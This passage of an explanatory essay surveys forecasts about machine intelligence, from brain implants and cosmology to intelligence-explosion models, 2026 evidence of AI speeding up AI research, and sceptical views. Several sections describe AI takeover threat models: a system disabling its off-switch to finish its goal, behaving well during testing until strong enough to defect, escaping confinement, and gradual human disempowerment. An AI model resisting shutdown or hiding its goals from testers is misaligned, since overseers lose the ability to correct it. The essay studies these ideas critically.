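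Sending information into the brain is much harder. In one long-term study that Xing and colleagues cite, electrical stimulation gave five people sensations of touch. No trial has put a memory or a skill into anyone's brain. Implants also carry medical risks. The BrainGate programme recorded 68 harmful events related to its device over 12,203 participant-days, about one per person every six months. Most were minor, but six were serious. A paralysed person may accept that risk, but a healthy person who can already use a phone has much less to gain.

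Current brain implants have modest data rates. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, had used a speech implant at home at about 56 words a minute. English carries roughly one bit per letter, because much of it is predictable, so this is between five and six bits per second. Neuralink reported about eight bits per second for Arbaugh's cursor in 2024. Ordinary conversation, at 150 words a minute, carries about fifteen. These implants do a great deal for people who can't speak or move, but they don't yet convey information as fast as ordinary speech.

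A merged mind would need a far closer connection between brain and machine than current implants provide. The main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of a human brain contains about 200 million fibres, while the larger long-term implants have around a thousand electrodes. If the number of electrodes doubled every two years, it would take about 35 years to match the number of fibres.

But more electrodes may not be enough to speed up communication. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes between the signals a device can record from the brain, the brain states software can recognise in those signals, and what a person chooses to express. An implant might detect a word that its user is only considering or has decided not to say. The user still has to select and confirm the message, and adding channels alone does not make this step faster.

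Jiang draws on a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who found that people typically make task-relevant choices at only about ten bits per second, in activities as varied as typing and memory tasks. Someone solving a Rubik's cube chooses the next turn a few times a second. The fingers, the spinal cord and the cube's mechanism do the rest, which doesn't count towards the ten bits. At this rate, eighty years of choices would fit in about two gigabytes. Jiang also doubts that anyone could upload a pianist's skill, since it depends on the pianist's hands, hearing and years of correcting errors.

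This is a strong objection to the idea that slow typing holds back people's thoughts. Jiang admits that people might form plans faster than they act on them, because the surveyed rates come from people acting through ordinary bodies. Kurzweil could also reply that he wants to extend thinking itself, not just speed up typing. But if the extra layers think while the person still makes choices at ten bits a second, the machine might be more like a very good adviser than a part of that person's mind.

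### When the machine does most of the thinking

Critics can accept the technology and still object that merger would not last. Kurzweil expects the machine part of a mind to at least double in power each year, while the biological part stays the same. If the two start out equal, the biological share after n years is

1 / (1 + 2ⁿ)

After ten years the biological part accounts for just under 0.1% of the mind's capacity, and after twenty, about one part in a million. Kurzweil accepts this. He wrote in 2005 that the nonbiological part would "ultimately predominate", and in 2024 that it would have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when people first linked their neocortices to the cloud. A mind that is 99.9999% machine would lose almost none of its capacity if it lost its biological part, though this leaves open whether the same person would survive. Merger could therefore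 turn out to be a slow way for machines to replace humans.

His main reply is that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will grow out of human civilisation and their designs will derive from the human brain. He also regards going beyond limits as the defining trait of the species, so people who extend their minds are doing what humans have always done. This argument makes his forecast easier to accept mainly by broadening the meaning of "human". Moravec called his robots a continuation of humanity for much the same reason, although he expected them to take over the planet.

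Merger writers have a better reply, which is that capacity is not the same as control. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet it mostly helps to carry out plans that other regions make. In Jiang's account, too, a few slow choices direct a huge amount of fast bodily work. A biological part with a tiny share of the capacity might therefore still set the goals. But the cerebellum does not make plans that the rest of the brain cannot understand. A person whose machine layers did so would have only nominal control, approving whatever plans those layers produced.

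People who decline the implants also have to live alongside those who accept them. In the dialogues of Kurzweil's 2005 book, a character named Molly suspects that she would face strong pressure to "go over to the other side". Kurzweil answers that the biosphere uses less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so superhuman minds could easily preserve it, as people preserve rain forests. Molly replies that people have not done very well with rain forests. Kurzweil shows that preserving biological humans would take few resources, but he can only hope that the minds controlling the rest would choose to do so.

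### Barrow and Tipler's cosmology

In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, intelligence fills the universe. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler had already considered whether it could last forever in their 1986 book, *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*. They treated life as information processing that could run on cells, computers or anything else that stores and changes information. On this definition, life can continue forever only if it can process infinitely many bits.

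Landauer's minimum cost for erasing a bit means that, at temperature T, energy E pays for at most

N = E / (kT ln 2)

erasures. Barrow and Tipler argued that N could grow without limit only if the universe stopped expanding and collapsed. The collapse would make everything hotter and each erasure more expensive. But if the universe shrank faster in some directions than in others, radiation would become hotter in some directions too, and life could run on the difference as a steam engine does. They calculated that the energy from this source would grow fast enough to outpace the rising cost.

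The universe would still end after a finite time, though its inhabitants might never experience the end. Suppose one second remains, and a mind has a million thoughts in the first half second, a million more in the next quarter, a million more in the next eighth, and so on. It has infinitely many thoughts before the second is over. The physicist Freeman Dyson had argued in 1979 for the opposite route, in which life in an ever-expanding universe survives by thinking more and more slowly and hibernating between thoughts.

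Barrow and Tipler's condition, unlike most claims about the distant future, depended on something astronomers could measure. If gravity is the only force that matters, the universe recollapses when its average density exceeds

ρ = 3H² / (8πG)

where H is the present rate of expansion and G is the gravitational constant. With modern values, this is about five or six hydrogen atoms per cubic metre. In 1986 nobody knew whether the universe contained that much matter.

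In 1998 two teams of astronomers published an answer based on exploding stars. Stars of a certain kind reach nearly the same peak brightness when they explode, so a fainter explosion must be farther away. The reddening of its light shows how much the universe has expanded since the explosion. The distant explosions were fainter than they would be in a universe whose expansion was slowing down. The expansion is speeding up, driven by what physicists call dark energy. Later measurements put the density of matter at only about a third of the critical value.

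Current evidence therefore does not point to a recollapse. Since 2024 a large survey of galaxies has found hints that dark energy is weakening, but weakening alone would not reverse the expansion. Tipler later proposed that future life would cancel the acceleration and bring about the collapse. This preserves his forecast, but no present measurement of the expansion could then count against it. The evidence about the expansion does not affect Barrow and Tipler's definition of life, because the definition makes no prediction about how the universe will end.

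Steady acceleration is also a problem for Dyson's plan. In theory, such a universe has a minimum temperature of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and once it is reached, thinking more slowly saves no more energy. At that temperature, converting the Sun's entire mass into energy would provide enough for only a finite number of bit erasures, about 10¹⁰⁰.

The accelerating expansion of the universe also limits Kurzweil's sixth epoch. It carries distant galaxies away so fast that even a ship leaving today at the speed of light could reach only about 5% of the observable universe's volume. Kurzweil wrote seven years after astronomers discovered the acceleration and still predicted that the entire universe would become saturated with intelligence. He thought the time this took would depend on whether anything can travel faster than light, but if nothing can, most of the universe will stay permanently out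 of reach.

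## The view that the outcome depends on how the first superhuman systems are built

Kurzweil could only hope that superhuman minds would choose to leave room for biological humans. Other writers think people can influence that choice, because what such minds do will depend on the goals they start with. On this view, succession, merger and human flourishing all remain possible, and the people who build the first superhuman systems will do much to determine which one happens.

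### From Vinge to the question of goals

The view grew out of the argument that the future is unknowable once superhuman intelligence exists, which seems to rule the view out. In 1983 the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in *Omni* magazine that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, after which the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". He also complained that novelists who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the passage in its *Singularity* entry. In 2001 Vinge explained that the future would become unknowable because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans.

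In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge argued that nobody could prevent or contain the change. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that bans it just lets another country develop it first. To show why confinement would fail, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have almost two years to plan while the captors spent a minute reading a note. Vinge called such a mind weakly superhuman because it is only a human mind running fast. He expected strongly superhuman minds to differ from ours roughly as much as ours differ from a dog's, and he doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of running at high speed. He also thought that building strict safety rules into a machine would make it less able, so competitors would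 build machines without them.

Yet Vinge also wrote that people had "the freedom to establish initial conditions". He compared this to starting an avalanche with a small push, and admitted that the right push might not be clear. If nobody can foresee anything beyond the singularity, people have no reason to prefer one push to another. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated this problem with Vinge on a futurist mailing list, starting with whether people could understand posthuman beings at all.

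The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, used chess to show how people might predict something about a mind cleverer than their own. A beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play equally well, but she can predict that he will win because she knows what he is trying to do. Likewise, someone who knew a superhuman system's goals could predict something about the world it would produce without understanding its methods. The comparison works best for a system with one fixed goal. If a system has many conflicting goals, or its goals change as it learns, an observer can predict much less from its current goals.

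### Why great ability need not bring good aims

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. A chess program, for instance, scores positions and searches for moves that lead to high scores. If a programmer reverses the sign of the scores, the program searches just as many positions just as quickly, but chooses moves that help it lose. Similarly, a superhuman system might understand human morality perfectly without being motivated to follow it.

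Some philosophers reply that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. But a superhuman system could be very good at achieving its goals without being rational in this sense. A stronger objection is that Bostrom's thesis concerns which minds are possible, and developers do not pick goals at random. They train today's language models on human writing and then reward them for being helpful, which might produce roughly decent aims more often than not.

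Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro therefore added a second argument, now known as instrumental convergence, which explains why even harmless-sounding goals could be dangerous. A system built to prove theorems, one built to make paperclips and one built to protect coral reefs could all do more with extra computers and money, and none could do anything once switched off. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of finishing its job if it keeps running, but a 20% chance that its operators will turn it off first. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Disabling the switch would raise this to 90%, whatever the job is.

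Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a mathematical version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In a simple case, a machine can let itself be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its preferences rank the four outcomes at random, there is a 75% chance that its favourite requires staying on. With 999 other outcomes instead of three, the chance is 99.9%.

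But the proof counts possible goals, not the goals that training produces. A system whose only goal is to answer one question by noon would gain little from seizing a factory, and trying might get it shut down. The argument is strongest for systems that pursue open-ended goals over long periods. Companies have good commercial reasons to build such systems, which can take over more of an employee's work.

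In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom combined the two arguments with a third claim, that the first project to build such a system might get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. He warned that good behaviour during testing would be poor evidence of good goals, because a system with bad goals would also have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to pursue them openly. The danger depends on how long people would have to notice and correct a mistake.

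### How fast ability could grow

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study this with a standard economic model of research:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which serves below as a rough stand-in for ability. It doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the computing power. Ȧ is the speed at which A improves, and L is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much added effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort doubles the speed. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as people use up the easier ideas.

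While humans do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI systems do it and effort rises in proportion to their ability, then L can be replaced by A, and the growth rate Ȧ/A is proportional to

A^(λ−β)

Every doubling of ability then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| λ − β | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Time for all later doublings as well |
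|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | About 41 months in total |
| 0 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | No limit |
| −0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | No limit |

When λ − β is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, and all the doublings together would take 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. The first ten take almost 40 of those months, and infinitely many more would follow in the next six weeks. No real machine can become infinitely able, so the model must fail before then, but ability might have risen a thousandfold by the time it does. When λ − β is −0.5, progress slows but does not stop, and ability is about 26 times higher after ten years.

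Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. In this model, he is right only if λ is greater than β. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

Even if λ exceeds β for a while, a bottleneck can end the acceleration. Suppose training a model has two necessary stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency does not quite double, and the other stage now accounts for 99% of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. A program that uses a chip at half its capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026)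 compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples. A robot that quickly strips the lower branches looks very productive on its first day, but that is a poor guide to how much of the tree it can reach.

### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the case for an intelligence explosion as a formal argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one beyond the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse.

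1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", so a war, a catastrophe or a firm decision to stop could prevent the outcome without refuting the argument.

He supported the second premise by arguing that people will probably create AI with a method they can extend. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot extend that method to make a child twice as clever, whereas engineers can usually improve a program or train it for longer. The third premise depends on a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines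 can design a successor 10% better than itself, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times as good as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no generation is more than about 21% better than the first.

David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues against the thesis in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He says that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow part of a process can hold back the rest, and that machines eventually run into physical limits. In his best-known example, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Chalmers had pointed out that modest differences in talent, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can lead to enormous differences in what people design. Thorstad replies that such cases could support at most a short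 burst of growth, whereas the hypothesis requires growth sustained through many rounds of improvement.

He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. This objection is less convincing because intelligence has no natural unit. A steady climb on one scale is exponential growth on another, and, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, the choice of scale does not affect whether a feedback loop sustains itself. Rising difficulty and bottlenecks are better objections, but they are claims about β and growth spurts, which researchers can try to measure. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that growth would continue for very long, but he does not rule out a few quick doublings, which might be enough for a system to escape its makers' control.

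### The evidence from 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Also in September, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a chart of its researchers' daily spending on coding agents (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The median researcher spent almost nothing in February and roughly $600 a day by late August. The spending shows how heavily researchers used the agents but not how much their research improved.

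Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether help of this kind is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or computing power. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year, so they assumed that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, which means each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

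Their rough estimate was 9%, based on Anthropic staff's report that Claude made them four times as productive and on the 16 points its models had gained by then since early 2025. At 9%, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the true rate even lower, but Cunningham and colleagues also think the rate is rising. In a METR (2026) note, two of them wrote that none of the evidence for bottlenecks was overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

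METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, published much more direct evidence in November. Its researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found the company's test scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They tentatively estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Without AI, then, Anthropic's progress would be only about 1.2 times its earlier pace. They found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year, but they judged that AI could not yet make highly significant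 contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

The estimate is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear right answers, unlike much real work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust.

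Staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. If these reports were accurate and the newer model were less than 4.5 points ahead of the previous one, the gain per point would exceed the 15% threshold. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. If researchers really were 12 times as productive, they should have sped up progress by much more than a factor of 1.9, unless something else, such as computing power for experiments, was holding them back.

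Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August the company did not believe its models had met the threshold. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told American regulators it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

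Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. So far, however, the public evidence shows only one change of pace, which either a self-reinforcing loop or a one-off improvement in tools would produce. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the difference precise with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If the number is 0.5, an 8% improvement leads to further improvements of 4%, 2% and 1%, and the effect dies away. If it is above 1, each round is larger than the last. Rapid progress is possible with a number below 1, and a loop may pass 1 before anyone sees the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace doubled again in less time than the first doubling took, with no extra growth in staff or computing power, that would be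 much stronger evidence of an intelligence explosion.

### Sudden loss of control and gradual loss of influence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the first superhuman system would probably kill everyone. Engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, not by writing goals into it, and nobody knows in detail what the numbers then do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweet foods because these supplied energy. Once people had the technology, they invented calorie-free sweeteners. A system that learns to please people in training might likewise want something that only coincided with pleasing them, and pursue it in some other way once it had the power. It would then take resources that people need to survive, for the reasons Bostrom and Omohundro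 gave.

They think engineers would have only one chance to get this right, because a method that works on weak systems might fail on the first one strong enough to defeat its makers, and then nobody would be left to correct the mistake. They therefore want governments to halt the development of superhuman AI worldwide.

Their comparison with evolution omits much of what developers can do. Evolution involved no planning or inspection, whereas developers can retrain a model, look for warning signs inside it and use other systems to watch it. If ability rises slowly, a model with bad goals may well act on them and fail while people can still learn from the failure. But after a rapid rise, the systems developers have studied may be a poor guide to the ones they are about to run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control.

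In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe how humanity could lose its influence without an intelligence explosion or a rebellious machine. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI fills these roles, the institutions can keep running with less and less need for people. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since rulers who do not depend on taxes have often been less responsive to their citizens. In 1993, Vinge had credited the engineer Eric Drexler with the darker remark that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens.

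One remedy is to use one institution to control another. For example, voters could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, as Moravec proposed. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the institutions influence one another. Companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits on lobbying, while AI systems wrote much of the news and entertainment that shape voters' opinions. No single decision would have to be disastrous. A ministry that replaced a slow human department with a fast automated one might serve the public better that year, and ministries that refused would put their countries at a competitive disadvantage.

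Pensioners are evidence against the strongest form of this argument. Few of them work, but in rich democracies they have considerable political influence because they vote. However, they live in states whose police, soldiers and civil servants are still human, and whose workers expect to retire one day. Nobody has yet seen whether voters would keep their influence if machines replaced all these people. Thorstad's objections do not rebut this argument, because gradual disempowerment requires only that machines become good and cheap enough to replace people, however long that takes.

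### Why present choices might matter so much

Either route could affect vastly more people than are alive today. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many lives the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could support. He assumed 10¹³ stars. With 10 billion biological humans living around each, the total is 10²³ people at a time. If future people instead ran as computer simulations, he assumed that the energy of one star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that one human mind needs 10¹⁷, which gives

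10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds

If a lifetime lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling these stars would mean up to 10³⁸ fewer lives. But the stars will last for billions of years, so Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Even if they lasted only one billion years, reducing the risk of losing that future by one percentage point would be worth as much as 10 million extra years of it.

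The sum assumes that it is a loss when someone who could have existed never does. Many people reject this because nobody exists to suffer the loss. The sum also doesn't show whether anyone can reduce the risk by a percentage point, or could tell if they had.

The effects of political decisions usually fade because dictators die, their successors have other ideas, and later generations forget what the founders of an institution wanted. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could remove these causes of change. A digital mind does not age, and an institution could keep exact copies of the minds that hold its founding values, consult them about new cases and restart them if their values drifted. If the institution were also powerful enough to stop any rival, it could pursue the same goals for millions of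 years, and perhaps trillions.

Exact copying makes this more plausible than it sounds. Suppose an institution stores its values in several places, each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in any year, and staff repair damaged copies annually to match the majority. With three copies, the majority would be corrupted about once in 3,400 years, and with eleven, about once in two billion years. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. Sabotage or a flaw in the original design would affect all of them at once, and copying doesn't protect against a coup by the people or machines in charge of the repairs. The argument also depends on somebody being able to give AI systems lasting goals in the first place, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

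A common objection to such reasoning is that nobody can foresee the distant effects of their actions. A medieval farmer who wanted to help people in 2026 would have had no idea where to begin. Part of the objection is that effects fade. If an unrelated event has a 1% chance each year of wiping out an act's effects, they last 100 years on average, and the number of people who could live after that makes no difference. Bostrom's large numbers of possible future people are therefore not enough to answer this part of the objection, but lock-in can answer it. If the yearly chance fell to one in a million, the same act would matter for a million years on average. Extinction is permanent even without an institution to maintain it.

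The objection is harder to answer when it concerns whether an act's lasting effects will be good or bad, and a permanent mistake is worse than a temporary one. People already disagree about whether their choices help or harm. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the details would help other developers go faster, though he accepted that leaving them out makes the findings harder to check. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that it can improve the whole industry by building advanced AI responsibly and setting an example. Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence. If well-informed people cannot agree on the effects of these choices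 over the next few years, nobody can be confident about their effects over millions of years. Measures that keep later choices open, such as making it possible to pause development or correct a system after its release, are easier to defend because they depend less on knowing what the right future is.

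## The view that machine intelligence will not transform the species

Writing, printing and electricity changed almost everything about how people live but did not change the species, and sceptics expect the same of machine intelligence. Some, including Thorstad, doubt that machines can keep improving themselves for long, and the physicist Theodore Modis doubts the growth curves behind many forecasts. Others raise objections that would apply even if machines became far more capable. Searle argued that a program understands nothing, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads no faster than institutions can absorb it. Scholars of religion and literature have traced the long-run forecasts to much older hopes.

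### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer running the right program literally has a mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used as an example a program by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but Schank's program could answer that he did not, because it stored a description of what usually happens in restaurants.

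Searle asked what it would be like to do the program's work himself.

1. He sits locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese characters are meaningless squiggles to him.
2. People outside give him one batch of Chinese writing and then another, with rules in English for matching the symbols in the two batches by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
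4. Unknown to him, the first batch describes what happens in restaurants, the second is a story and the third is a list of questions. The rules are the program, and the symbols he hands back are the answers.
5. The rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

Searle still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. If the people outside also gave him stories in English, his answers would be just as good, but he would know what they meant. He does everything the computer does, so he concluded that the computer understands nothing either. In his words, it has "a syntax but no semantics", meaning rules for handling symbols but no grasp of what they stand for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he meant to show that digital computers cannot understand language or think, now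 or in the future. If he succeeded, better programming will not change that.

Some AI researchers replied that the man is only part of a system that includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But a system inside a person can have abilities that the person lacks. A man's immune system can tell one virus from another, although he can't. Searle considered this version of the reply too. He said that the only reason to believe the system understands Chinese when the man doesn't is that the answers are good, and his example calls into question whether good answers show understanding.

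The example also makes it easy to imagine a man shuffling a few slips of paper. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers performs about 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word or part of a word it produces. At one operation a second, the man would need more than 6,000 years for each one. It is hard to trust anyone's intuition about what a process on that scale could understand.

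Other critics suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and legs, or having it simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied by imagining the man inside the robot, unaware that some of the symbols come from the camera and others move the legs. For the simulated brain, he imagined the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understood Chinese.

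Searle wrote that brains are machines and that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain would think too, perhaps even one with a different chemistry. He denied only that running a program could be enough for thought.

### Power without understanding

Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and asked why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. The comparison works for understanding but not for many other abilities, since a simulated chess player produces real moves and an autopilot lands a real aircraft. Searle accepted that a system can have human abilities without understanding, as in his example of an adding machine.

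This limits what we can conclude from his argument about the future of the species. Everything alive descends from the first self-copying molecules, which understood nothing. If programs without understanding could run mines, write laws and design better programs, they might displace people just as surely as programs with minds would.

The argument counts more strongly against theories that treat people and machines as the same kind of thing. Searle thought the phrase "information processing" is ambiguous. A woman reading a story processes information in that she knows what the words are about, while a computer does so only in the way a stomach or a hurricane does, in that an observer can describe its inputs and outputs as information. If he is right, Stonier's single spectrum of intelligence, from microorganisms through people to machines, treats two different things as one.

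In a milder, present-day version of the argument, AI systems do solve problems, but their goals and standards come from people. A living cell must repair itself and take in food or it dies, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad, whereas nothing is good or bad for a language model in this way. People wrote the texts it learned from, chose what to reward and decide which answers count as correct. On this view, AI extends human intelligence, as writing did, and has no purposes of its own that could make it a rival.

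It is fair to say that machines get their goals from people. But a thermostat keeps heating a house after the owners have moved out, and a system can still do better at a goal people gave it by avoiding being switched off, as Bostrom and Omohundro argued. It also matters which people set the goals. If a few companies set them for machines that did most of the world's work, everyone else could lose influence.

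### AI as normal technology

In 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known recent case for scepticism about rapid change. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but over decades. In a talk with the same title as their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from a discovery to its effects on society into four stages.

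| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps users | Able models are often unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and some uses are unsafe |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms must change |

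A language model that passes the bar exam has completed only the first stage. Lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions, and a model that invents court cases is of little use to them until someone makes it reliable. Lawyers then have to learn when to trust it, and law firms have to change how they train juniors and charge clients. Prospect magazine recounts that Narayanan and Kapoor studied attempts in hospitals to predict conditions such as sepsis with AI, and that these attempts often failed in critical use.

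The main historical comparison used to support this view is the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Better motors alone would not have brought the gains sooner.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so an AI system can't remove them by improving its own design. Even if a model designed a perfect drug, doctors would still need time to test it on patients. Air traffic controllers still rely on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not upgrading are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also want many of these limits to stay in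 place, so their prediction of slow change is partly a recommendation.

They also doubt that machines will leave people far behind at most tasks. Chess rewards massive calculation, but an election forecast depends mostly on the polls, and more calculation can't make up for missing data. Human ability also isn't fixed by biology. People with Stone Age brains can forecast elections because they have statistics and computers, and AI will be another tool that extends what they can do. Tools have already multiplied human abilities many times over without changing the species' bodies and brains much.

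But machines could change the world without outdoing the best people at anything. If they matched those people at every task for a hundredth of the cost, employers would have little reason to hire humans. Experience so far is more reassuring. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would surpass them within five years. Narayanan points to projections that the profession will grow for decades.

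### Adoption and output in 2026

The best data on how far AI has spread among American businesses come from the US Census Bureau. The bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In November 2025 it stopped asking whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether the firm had used AI in any business function in the past two weeks, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable.

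Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17 to 20% of firms reported using AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation of the bureau's data, shows the share for all firms rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% at the start of October 2026. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029.

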